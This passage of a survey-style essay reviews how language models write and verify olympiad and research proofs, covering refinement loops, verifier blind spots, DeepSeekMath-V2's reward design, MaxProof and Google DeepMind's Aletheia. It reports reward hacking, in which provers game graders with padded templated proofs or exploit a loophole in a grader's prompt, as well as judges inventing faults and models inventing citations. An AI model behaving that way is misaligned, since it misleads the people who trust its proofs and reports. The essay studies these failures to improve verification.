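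The prompt also forbids the verifier to correct errors or fill gaps, probably because a model that can fill a gap may do so inadvertently and then approve the repaired proof instead of the one submitted. Repairs would also use up reasoning tokens meant for checking.

The bug report is meant to raise *c*, the share of wrong answers that get repaired. Step 4 protects *k*, the share of right answers that stay right, by removing false alarms before the reviser acts on them.

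### The scores

The comparison figures come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions soon after they take place. It used best of 32, in which the model writes 32 proofs and then picks one.

| Model | Best of 32 | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Five of six problems is 83.3%, although Huang and Yang report 85.7%. The Grok 4 baseline is also uncertain, since *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives it 5.0 points out of 42, or 11.9%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result much. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five problems that summer, and DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to grade proofs, did so later in the year.

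All three models failed on Problem 6, which concerns covering a grid with tiles. Gemini found an easy upper bound and then tried to prove that nothing smaller was possible. Its argument relied on every tile lying wholly to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can lie to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of the one in another.

MathArena then ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. According to Huang and Yang, the loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. This is better evidence than the olympiad result because the code was public before the competition and other people ran it.

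### Other explanations for the gain

Huang and Yang call the verifier-guided loop essential. Their experiment can't really show this, because the loop and the baseline differ in several other ways.

For one thing, the prompts may not have been equally demanding. Balunovic and colleagues found that many of Grok 4's first responses were extremely brief, often giving only a final answer. Huang and Yang's solver prompt requires every step to be justified, which could have fixed this problem without a loop. Similarly, in Self-Refine, a clearer first prompt helped more than the feedback did.

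The two methods also use different amounts of compute. For best of 32, the model writes 32 proofs and judges them in pairs in a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons, so each submitted proof takes about 63 calls. The loop needs at least seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks) but can use far more. When *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different set of problems, it allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem and up to 30 iterations of checking and fixing per run, or as many as 3,000 iterations per problem. Huang and Yang do not say how many runs their solutions took.

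MathArena's scores average four complete attempts, each graded by two people. Huang and Yang report that the loop produced a correct proof of each problem, but not how many runs they made, so their result doesn't show how often the loop succeeds. They also don't report how often a run ended by accepting a wrong proof. Their main evidence is the text of the proofs, which they print in full, and they describe no independent grading of the olympiad solutions.

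Hints are less of a problem. In the first two versions of the paper, Gemini was told to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. These two problems account for 13 of the roughly 22 points Gemini gained from the loop, since its best-of-32 proofs averaged only 1.0 and 0.0 points on them. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got correct proofs of both problems using more computation. The final results for all three models use no hints.

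Part of the gain could also come from selection rather than revision. One of MathArena's judges looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. By that estimate, choosing among drafts roughly tripled Gemini's score, using a much cruder check than a bug report. A stricter verifier choosing among more drafts might have done better still without any refinement.

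A cleaner test would give both methods the same solver prompt, verifier and number of tokens, then grade several complete runs of each. It is fair to conclude that the procedure as a whole greatly improved these models' proofs, but without such a test it is hard to say how much the refinement contributed. Google DeepMind later made an equal-compute comparison for its research agent, Aletheia.

### What five clean checks are worth

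Huang and Yang did not benchmark their verifier because that was not their aim. They say from experience that it seldom misses critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed. The second claim depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are independent from one run to the next.

Suppose a wrong proof passes one check with probability 0.3. If the checks are independent, it passes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Suppose instead that a fifth of wrong proofs contain an error the verifier never detects, and that the rest pass each check with probability 0.125. A single check still passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of wrong proofs, so one round of checking can't distinguish the two verifiers. Their pass rates diverge quickly when the checks are repeated. The last column assumes that a right proof passes each check with probability 0.9, independently.

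| Clean checks required | Wrong proofs passing, independent checks | Wrong proofs passing, shared blind spot | Right proofs passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% | 59% |

With the blind spot, nearly all the benefit comes from the second check, and later checks mostly reject correct proofs. The loop then revises and rechecks those proofs, so the main drawback is the extra time.

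Even with independent checks, 0.24% understates the risk for a loop that keeps searching until something passes, because a streak of five lucky passes can start at many points in a run of up to 30 checks. At a pass rate of 0.3 per check, a run that never finds a correct proof still has about a 4% chance of such a streak, and a hundred of these runs would almost certainly produce at least one. The verifier was probably stricter than this on some problems, because in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* all 100 runs ended without an accepted proof on two of the advanced problems, which would be very unlikely for even one problem at a pass rate of 0.3.

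Refinement makes the verifier's blind spots a bigger problem. The reviser keeps changing the proof until the verifier stops reporting errors, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones the verifier can't detect.

### Measured blind spots

NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 olympiad provides the measurements that Huang and Yang lack. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with further reinforcement learning on proofs, and one fine-tuned on examples of writing and checking proofs. Each version checked 300 proofs eight times. A panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supplied the reference grades, and a proof counted as correct only if it received full marks.

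| Verifier | Clean checks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The sample deliberately included many difficult proofs that had scored well, so these rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary drafts. Even so, nearly a third of the wrong proofs passed all eight checks by the general release. If the checks were independent and equally likely to pass every wrong proof, each check would have to pass 87% of them. It's more plausible that some wrong proofs pass almost every time.

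A separate experiment is even harder to reconcile with independence between the checks. Each version ran the loop alone on 30 problems and accepted a proof only if it passed every one of at least 60 checks. The general release accepted proofs for 23 problems, which would have earned 161 points if all were correct, but the jury gave them 145. The fine-tuned version accepted proofs for 21 problems, and these lost no points. Training the verifier seems to have prevented errors that repeating the checks did not.

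Adding a different verifier helped when it made different errors from the first. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them, but the general release rejected only two. One of the two proofs that the reinforcement-learning version also accepted had only a minor formal flaw. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion, yet it passed all 24 checks. If each check independently had a 0.3 chance of accepting the proof, the chance of passing all 24 would be less than one in a trillion.

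Models from different families can miss some of the same errors. At the contest, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifier and the outside jury had both estimated about 32, because they gave more credit than the official graders to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which officially received one point each.

Changing how the verifier works can help more than running it again. OSVerify, a proof checker described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, has one agent propose possible errors and another decide whether each is real, which is close to steps 3 and 4 of Huang and Yang's loop. With gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, and a limit of 5% on correct proofs rejected, it caught 70.4% of wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. A vote among 16 ordinary checks caught 38.4%. OSVerify also beat voting at every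 matched token budget, so extra compute alone doesn't explain the difference. These results suggest that the review in step 4, though labeled "optional", may be important.

### Whether stronger models still need it

Newer models still make the kind of mistake the loop is meant to fix. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 olympiad in a similar loop. The model could reach the correct final answers, but its first proofs often lost marks for errors and gaps.

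Moshkov and colleagues' results suggest that refinement improves scores beyond what extra drafts alone would achieve. Their general-release model had proofs accepted for 5 of 30 problems after one round and 23 after eight, and the jury's score for those proofs rose from 34 to 145 out of 210. For the reinforcement-learning version, doubling the first-round drafts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its top-ranked proofs only from 135 to 139, whereas eight rounds of the loop reached 180. The loop could produce up to 1,024 drafts, so the comparison doesn't use equal compute, but the small gain from doubling makes it unlikely that sampling alone would match the loop's score.

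The benefit of self-checking depends on how hard the problems are. *Discover and Prove* (2026) tested the effect of switching off self-verification and self-correction in an agent that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. On easier sets, the checks seemed to hurt performance, perhaps because they led the model to question its own work too much. The two-rate formula predicts this for a model that gets most answers right at first. On harder sets, the checks remained crucial, but there was little further gain after about ten iterations.

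One of the loop's designers, Huang (2026), has since argued in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that a stronger model needs a simpler workflow. For the hardest of three problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote four solutions to each part, merged them in pairs, then merged the results. A human grader gave the agent full marks in all five runs, but the model was released after the contest and its training data may have included the problems.

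Merging still involves verification, but Huang points out that it is easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to judge one solution alone. On two parts of the problem, 5 of the 20 drafts had the same mistake, an extra minus sign that turned a force pushing a mass away into one pulling it back. Huang suspects that the model made this mistake because it has seen too many springs, which do pull a mass back. Whenever a draft with the wrong sign was merged with one that had the right sign, the merged solution had the right sign. If a quarter of drafts have the error, two drafts will both have it about 6% of the time, and four drafts will all have it about 0.4% of the time. With two such parts, an agent using only two drafts should avoid the error in both about 88% of the time, close to Huang's rough estimate of 90% for a perfect score. The method works because most drafts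 were right, so it would help much less on a problem like the olympiad's Problem 6, where every model failed.

On research problems, loops still seem to help strong models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes Rethlas, which alternates between a generator that keeps a record of its failed attempts and a verifier that starts each check in a new conversation. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol refuted a conjecture about matroids (a generalisation of linear independence) in about five hours, while the model's strongest web version did not finish. These are selected cases from people who helped build the system. Rethlas can also search the literature, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loop. Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, expects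 stronger models to make detailed instructions unnecessary, but sees no obvious reason why they would remove the need to keep the generator and verifier separate.

A proof that the loop accepts may still be wrong. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, reported that their own GPT-5 loop had also solved five of the six 2025 problems. They planned to translate each accepted proof into Lean and have a person check that the translated statement matched the original problem. This took much longer than they expected, and the report opens with a warning that none of its proofs should yet be taken as correct.

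## Training a model to grade its own proofs

The prompted loop of 2025 used existing models without further training, whereas DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, trained a model specifically to grade proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response had tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could revise the proof once the verifier had reported the flaws, so its weakness was in assessing its own work.

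Training for mathematics usually rewards correct final answers, which does little to fix this because a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid proof and many proofs have no final answer to check.

### Rewarding corrections with an answer key

A year earlier, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers to problems that do have an answer key. The model answered a competition problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. The key was available only during training.

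Showing the model examples of successful corrections barely helped. In one version, its accuracy was 55.0% both before and after the review, because it had stopped changing its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had much the same effect. A model can get its second answer right by correcting a wrong first answer or by keeping a right one, and with training, the model tended to keep its first answer.

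The SCoRe method has two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers but penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them, which is positive when a wrong answer becomes right and negative when a right answer becomes wrong.

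The last two columns show the results as the rates in the two-rate formula: *k*, the share of right answers kept, and *c*, the share of wrong answers repaired.

| Model | First answer | After review | *k* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The model mainly learned not to change correct answers. Without the bonus, the gain from review fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so the rates may differ in later rounds.

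### A reward for finding real faults

SCoRe's bonus depends on knowing which answers are right. For proofs, Shao and colleagues first had to build something that could tell. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, and had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
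- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any faults and gives a score on the same scale. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward is

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

A verifier that gives a worthless proof 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives it full marks earns nothing.

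This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it justifies the score with an error the proof doesn't contain. Its report would then be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, in which another model checks the verifier's analysis. They trained this meta-verifier on analyses that experts had rated. An analysis got 0 if all the faults it reported were false and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if all the faults were real, the wording was accurate and the verifier's score fitted the faults. The verifier's reward then became *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>, so an invented fault could cancel the reward for a correct score.

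The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured this improvement, so some of the rise may reflect its biases.

Meta-verification addresses false alarms, not missed errors. The meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only *R*<sub>score</sub> penalises the omission. If a proof is worth 0.5 and the verifier can't locate the minor fault, it therefore does better to call the proof perfect, which earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, than to give the right score for an invented reason, which earns 1 × 0 = 0. The accuracy of the scores didn't change, which suggests that this incentive did little harm in practice.

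### Making honesty pay

The proof writer, or generator, starts as a copy of the trained verifier. It writes a proof and then assesses it under the same rubric. The verifier scores the proof (*R*<sub>Y</sub>) and the self-assessment (*R*<sub>Z</sub>), and the generator's reward combines them:

*R* = 0.76 *R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 *R*<sub>Z</sub>

*R*<sub>Z</sub> is again *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>, except that *R*<sub>score</sub> now compares the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's.

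Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. The proof contributes 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, regardless of how the generator assessed it. An honest self-assessment that identifies the real faults adds the full 0.24, for a total of 0.62. If the generator instead claims the proof is perfect, its score is off by 0.5, so the self-assessment adds at most 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, for a total of at most 0.50.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Honest, well-founded self-assessment | Claim of perfection |
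|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Correctness still matters more than honesty. A correct proof with a worthless self-assessment earns a reward of 0.76, more than a flawed proof earns with even the most honest self-assessment. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing, then report any that remain.

The reward discourages false claims of success, but it also encourages the generator to leave out minor faults when it is uncertain about them. Suppose the generator assigns probability *q* to a minor fault being real. Reporting the fault earns 0.24*q* on average for the self-assessment, because a false report earns nothing. Claiming that the proof is perfect earns 0.24(1 − *q*/2) on average. Reporting therefore gives the higher expected reward only when *q* is above two thirds. For a fatal fault, the threshold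 is one half.

It is unclear how much the honesty term contributes. Moshkov and colleagues largely copied this reward design for their 2026 olympiad system but set the weights to 1 and 0, so self-assessment did not affect the reward. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold, using separate calls for verification. They trained the reinforcement-learning version only on writing proofs, yet it was a stricter verifier than the general release. The honesty term may matter most when a model has to write and judge a proof in the same response.

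### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels for new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times, independently.
2. If an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
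3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives checking, the proof is labelled 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded.

This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Running many analyses also helps, because one may catch a fault that another misses. If each has a 10% chance of finding a fault, at least one of 30 independent analyses will find it about 96% of the time. The new labels improve the verifier, which then trains a better generator. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and quality checks showed that they agreed well with experts.

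The procedure fails when a proof contains a fault that the verifier misses no matter how many times it checks. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

### Refinement, search and the contest scores

The finished model can refine its own work without a separate verifier. It writes a proof with a self-assessment, reads both in a new call, and revises until it gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, with 32 independent runs per problem. Average scores rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. For each problem, they also selected the proof the model had rated highest, and these proofs scored much better than the average run.

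In this test, the model's own verifier graded the proofs by majority vote over 32 analyses. Training had optimized the generator to score well with this kind of verifier, so the improvement may partly come from proofs that are more likely to pass the verifier without being more correct.

The search used for the contests is much larger. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, the harness selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report faults. The model writes a revision for each pair, and the revisions join the pool. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

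Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (*Escaping the Cognitive Well*, 2026) put the maximum at 64K calls and about $3,000 per problem. Their count matches 64 × 64 × 16, which allows for only 64 new proofs per round. If each of the eight analyses leads to its own revision, as Shao and colleagues' description suggests, a full search would take about half a million calls.

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
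| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league, one attempt | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The model's own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, up to 8 attempts | Scores rise with more attempts | The model's own verifier |
| IMO 2025, large search | 5 of 6 problems (83.3%) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024, large search | 4 of 6 problems and part of a fifth (73.8%) | Experts |
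| Putnam 2024, large search | 118 of 120 points | Experts |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. More relevant to self-grading, every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, while on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. That is a good record, but it covers only 24 problems. A wrong proof in Moshkov and colleagues' work passed all of its 24 checks, so a unanimous verdict can still be wrong. Shao and colleagues also don't mention removing the test contests from the problems they collected online, although all three contests took place before the paper appeared.

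On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, DeepSeek's experts gave the model 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper from outside DeepSeek, retested the model with another DeepSeek model as the judge and got similar scores of 99.5% and 57.7%. The paper's own model uses about a tenth as many active parameters, and its score on the advanced half rose from 40.7% to 53.4% over five rounds of checking and revising. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that SU-01, another compact model, reached gold-medal level with a similar mix of proof-level rewards and self-verification.

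### Getting there with prompts

None of these results separates the benefit of the training from that of the search. Dang and colleagues most seriously challenge the need for training, although they agree that ordinary self-grading fails. They describe "cognitive wells", in which repeated refinement settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader judge correct. Huang and Yang's prompted loop found proofs that passed five checks in a row for 28 of the 30 problems in the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, but most of those proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's prompt that the solver had exploited.

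Their remedy is to test disputed claims separately from the proof. When the solver gets stuck, a model extracts the unproved statements that the proof relies on. Fresh copies of the solver, which haven't seen the proof, then try to prove each statement and its negation. If a copy proves a negation, the solver has good reason to abandon the approach instead of patching it again.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this pipeline scored 87.6% on the advanced problems at about $9 each. Gemini is much newer than DeepSeekMath-V2, so a fairer comparison uses DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.2% in a single call and 66.7% with the pipeline, slightly above DeepSeekMath-V2's 61.9%. An automatic grader scored DeepSeek-V3.2 and experts scored DeepSeekMath-V2, so the small lead means little. A good enough procedure still seems able to make up for much of the specialised training.

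### When training rewards persuasive proofs

A prover that MiniMax was training learned to exploit its grader. In this early run, described in *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single judge model scored proofs against a rubric. Scores rose for several hundred training steps, but the proofs nearly tripled in length, more than 80% came to follow the same template, and phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the difficult steps of the arguments. The share of proofs that scored high in training but low with an independent judge rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, according to MiniMax's blog version of the paper.

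Among 30 proofs with perfect training scores, the independent judge considered 5 correct, 15 partly correct and 10 wrong. The judge wasn't fully reliable either. One proof addressed a 2010 olympiad problem that asks whether moving coins between six boxes can leave an enormous number in the last box and none in the others. The prover correctly answered yes but asserted the crucial step without proving it. The judge gave the proof 0.05 and wrongly said the answer was no, claiming that a certain weighted sum of the coins, modulo 2011, never changes.

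The correct answer is yes, and the sum does change. One permitted move replaces a coin in the first box (weight 1) with two coins in the second (weight 2 each), which adds 3 to the sum. The proof deserved a low score, but the judge's main reason was invented. Meta-verification targets this failure.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when training verifiers. Reinforcement learning improved the models' results on measures of proof grading but did not make them more precise when judging final answers. The researchers concluded that current models often reward style or procedure over valid mathematics.

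For its next model, M3, MiniMax made the verifier strict. The company considered its own models too weak at verification to follow DeepSeek's approach, so it used outside models as judges. Simple rules first give malformed or overlong responses a zero, and another model rewrites the rest in a standard format. Three judges then score each proof, two with a rubric and one without, and the lowest score becomes the reward. MiniMax's reasoning is that accepting a flawed proof teaches the prover to write more like it, which is worse than rejecting a correct proof, since that usually wastes only one proof among many.

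A verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs can become too strict and reject nearly everything. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) selected difficult cases for about 2,000 expert labels, and most of the proofs were flawed. To correct the imbalance, it repaired flawed proofs and, if the repaired versions passed a check, added them as correct examples.

MiniMax also trained M3 to act as a verifier. Its reward was based 70% on matching the errors that the strict judges had listed and 30% on matching their overall verdict. Unlike meta-verification, this reward directly penalises missed errors, but it can also penalise the verifier for finding a real error that the judges overlooked.

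### What MaxProof's search added

At test time, M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each four times and keeps the lowest of the four scores. For up to ten rounds, it writes two revisions of each of four promising proofs, one that patches the reported errors and one that tries a different approach. It stops early if two proofs get perfect scores, and a knockout tournament among the leading proofs picks the final one. MiniMax reports that some of the largest gains came from telling the verifier to separate what is written in the proof from what the verifier has filled in itself.

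Chen and colleagues compare the search with a single attempt by the same model. Their round-by-round results also let readers compare the search with the best of the 32 first drafts. Scores are out of 42. USAMO is the United States' national olympiad.

| Contest | One attempt | Best first drafts | Submitted after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 36 |

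The search improved on a single attempt by 8 and 10 points but used far more compute. The first drafts suggest that the two gains had different sources. Refinement added 11 points on the IMO but nothing to the submitted score on the USAMO, where selecting the best first draft would have been enough. These figures need some caution because the best of 32 drafts shouldn't score below a single attempt, so the columns probably come from different samples or graders. Also, according to the notes on one USAMO problem, its first perfect proof appeared in round 4, not among the first drafts.

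Selection also lost points. On the second USAMO problem, the tournament chose a proof worth 2 points, although a late rewrite was worth 6. Experts who reviewed the submitted proofs confirmed that every one with full marks was complete and correct. They also found that some relied on exhaustive case analysis without identifying the problem's central idea, as one might expect from a model trained to avoid a strict grader's objections.

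A more serious question is whether the verifier was given reference solutions in the contest runs. Its published prompt has a slot for one, and that help wouldn't exist for a new problem.

### Verifiers that do their own calculations

All the verifiers described so far mainly read the solution, so a plausible error in the text can carry over into the check. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution to a counting problem puts the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34 at 5,884. An ordinary model grader repeated that number in its review and passed the solution. The paper's "agentic verifier" ran a short Python program, got the correct value of 5,984 and rejected the solution.

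The agentic verifier uses two agents to check a solution. One works forward from the premises and checks whether each step supports the next. The other works back from the conclusion and checks whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. Both plan their checks first and can run code. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both agents.

In one test, verifiers chose among 128 answers to each of 500 competition problems. The trained verifier chose correctly 79.0% of the time. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over a model that only outputs a score, which reached 53.8%. The gain was 6.6 points over a closer competitor, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B used as an ordinary judge, which reached 72.4%. A version of the trained verifier without Python also beat the original model by a wide margin, which suggests that code accounts for only part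 of the benefit. Each verification used about 8,300 tokens, compared with 2,600 for the base model, and took nearly three times as long.

The verifier's reports also helped another model revise its answers. On questions from China's 2023 college entrance exam, one revision using these reports raised accuracy from about 37% to 75.6%, compared with 64.9% using the ordinary judge's feedback. Two more rounds with the verifier raised accuracy only to 76.4%. If the first round's rates (*k* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.64) had continued, accuracy would have settled near 93%. But *c* fell to about 0.14 in the second round, probably because the first had already fixed the easier errors.

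These tests use problems with known answers. For research-level proofs, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that checks each step separately and traces any outside result the step relies on. The agent rejected every invalid proof in a set of 21 that experts had judged, including some that presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous style. It failed to verify three valid proofs because the underlying model lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists in those fields leave unstated.

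## Aletheia on open research problems

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems may lack both precise wording and a known solution of a few pages, and often only a handful of people can judge a proposed proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think. Deep Think is a form of the Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel.

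### Separating the check from the reasoning

Aletheia has three parts, each of which makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model. A generator writes a candidate solution and a verifier checks it. The verifier can accept the solution, send it to a reviser for repair, or find it so flawed that the generator has to start again. Repaired solutions go back to the verifier. If no solution passes within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it found none.

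Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the design resembles Huang and Yang's olympiad loop. The option to restart is useful because repeated patching can lead to a wrong proof that both writer and checker accept, which Dang and colleagues called a cognitive well.

Feng and colleagues used a separate verifier because they had noticed that a model, with suitable prompts, recognises flaws in its solution once it can no longer see the reasoning behind it. They suggest two possible reasons why it misses these flaws earlier. Training may encourage models to guess or bluff, presumably because a confident answer sometimes earns a reward and an admission of failure doesn't. Or the long chain of reasoning may mislead the model into rating its conclusion as more probable than the written solution warrants.

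An experiment could distinguish these two explanations. If the reasoning is misleading, a verifier that is shown it should miss more errors than one that isn't, even with identical instructions. If the cause is bluffing, switching the task from answering to checking should help whether or not the reasoning is visible. Feng and colleagues report no such test. Shao and colleagues found that a model tends to approve a proof it has just written in the same response, which fits either explanation.

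### What the loop and the tools added

Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Deep Think running on the same underlying model. On the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, higher than Deep Think at any level of compute, including levels above Aletheia's own. It declined to answer one problem and scored 96% on the other 29. On FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia also beat Deep Think at every level of compute. It answered fewer than 60% of these exercises, and over 82% of its answers were right.

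Aletheia's compute varies by problem, so the two systems are only roughly matched. This is still a much fairer test of a loop than Huang and Yang's comparison with best of 32.

Another comparison used 13 problems from the Erdős study described below. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia. The comparison overstates Aletheia's advantage because Aletheia had already solved all 13, and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed. The same bias affects a comparison on the prompts behind five research papers that Aletheia had contributed to. Deep Think succeeded on three of the five with similar total compute. One of its failures was on a paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia.

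Research proofs rely on published results, and a model without search often invents them. When asked about a knot, one such model cited a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, complete with volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not solve this. After extensive training to use search, the model rarely made up papers, but it still misreported real ones. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by János Galambos that contains no such result. A verifier that checked only whether the paper exists would accept that citation.

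Python made little difference to calculation errors, probably because Gemini already calculated well. Code was more useful to the much smaller model in Zhang and colleagues' verifier.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind a huge number of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. "Open" roughly meant only that at least one mathematician had looked online for a published solution and not found one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

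| Stage | Number | Share of gradable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 | – |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 12 answers that people couldn't grade were ambiguous, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues admit that working quickly may have made this round less accurate. Answers could also count as correct if they needed only small repairs. In one solution, Aletheia cited a theorem that nobody could find, with the wrong exponents, but the argument worked once the team substituted a similar theorem from another paper.

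Few of the 13 answers were new. Five pointed to published solutions, and people later found several of the others in the literature. The count of new solutions, some of them partial, fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature, and then to four in the later paper on Aletheia. One answer had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 article whose authors seem not to have realised that it settled an Erdős problem. Another problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

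This search, together with working out the intended meaning of each problem, took longer than any other step. The team also read Aletheia's logs to make sure it hadn't looked up the solutions it seemed to rediscover. The logs can't rule out what Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism", in which the model reproduces a proof from its training data without attribution.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

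The other 50 technically correct answers solved problems Erdős hadn't meant to pose. Most of these misunderstandings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean additive convolution or Dirichlet convolution. Bloom's site states its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem far too easy.

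One of the 13 successes shows how much a single condition can matter. Problem 654 concerns *n* points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no:

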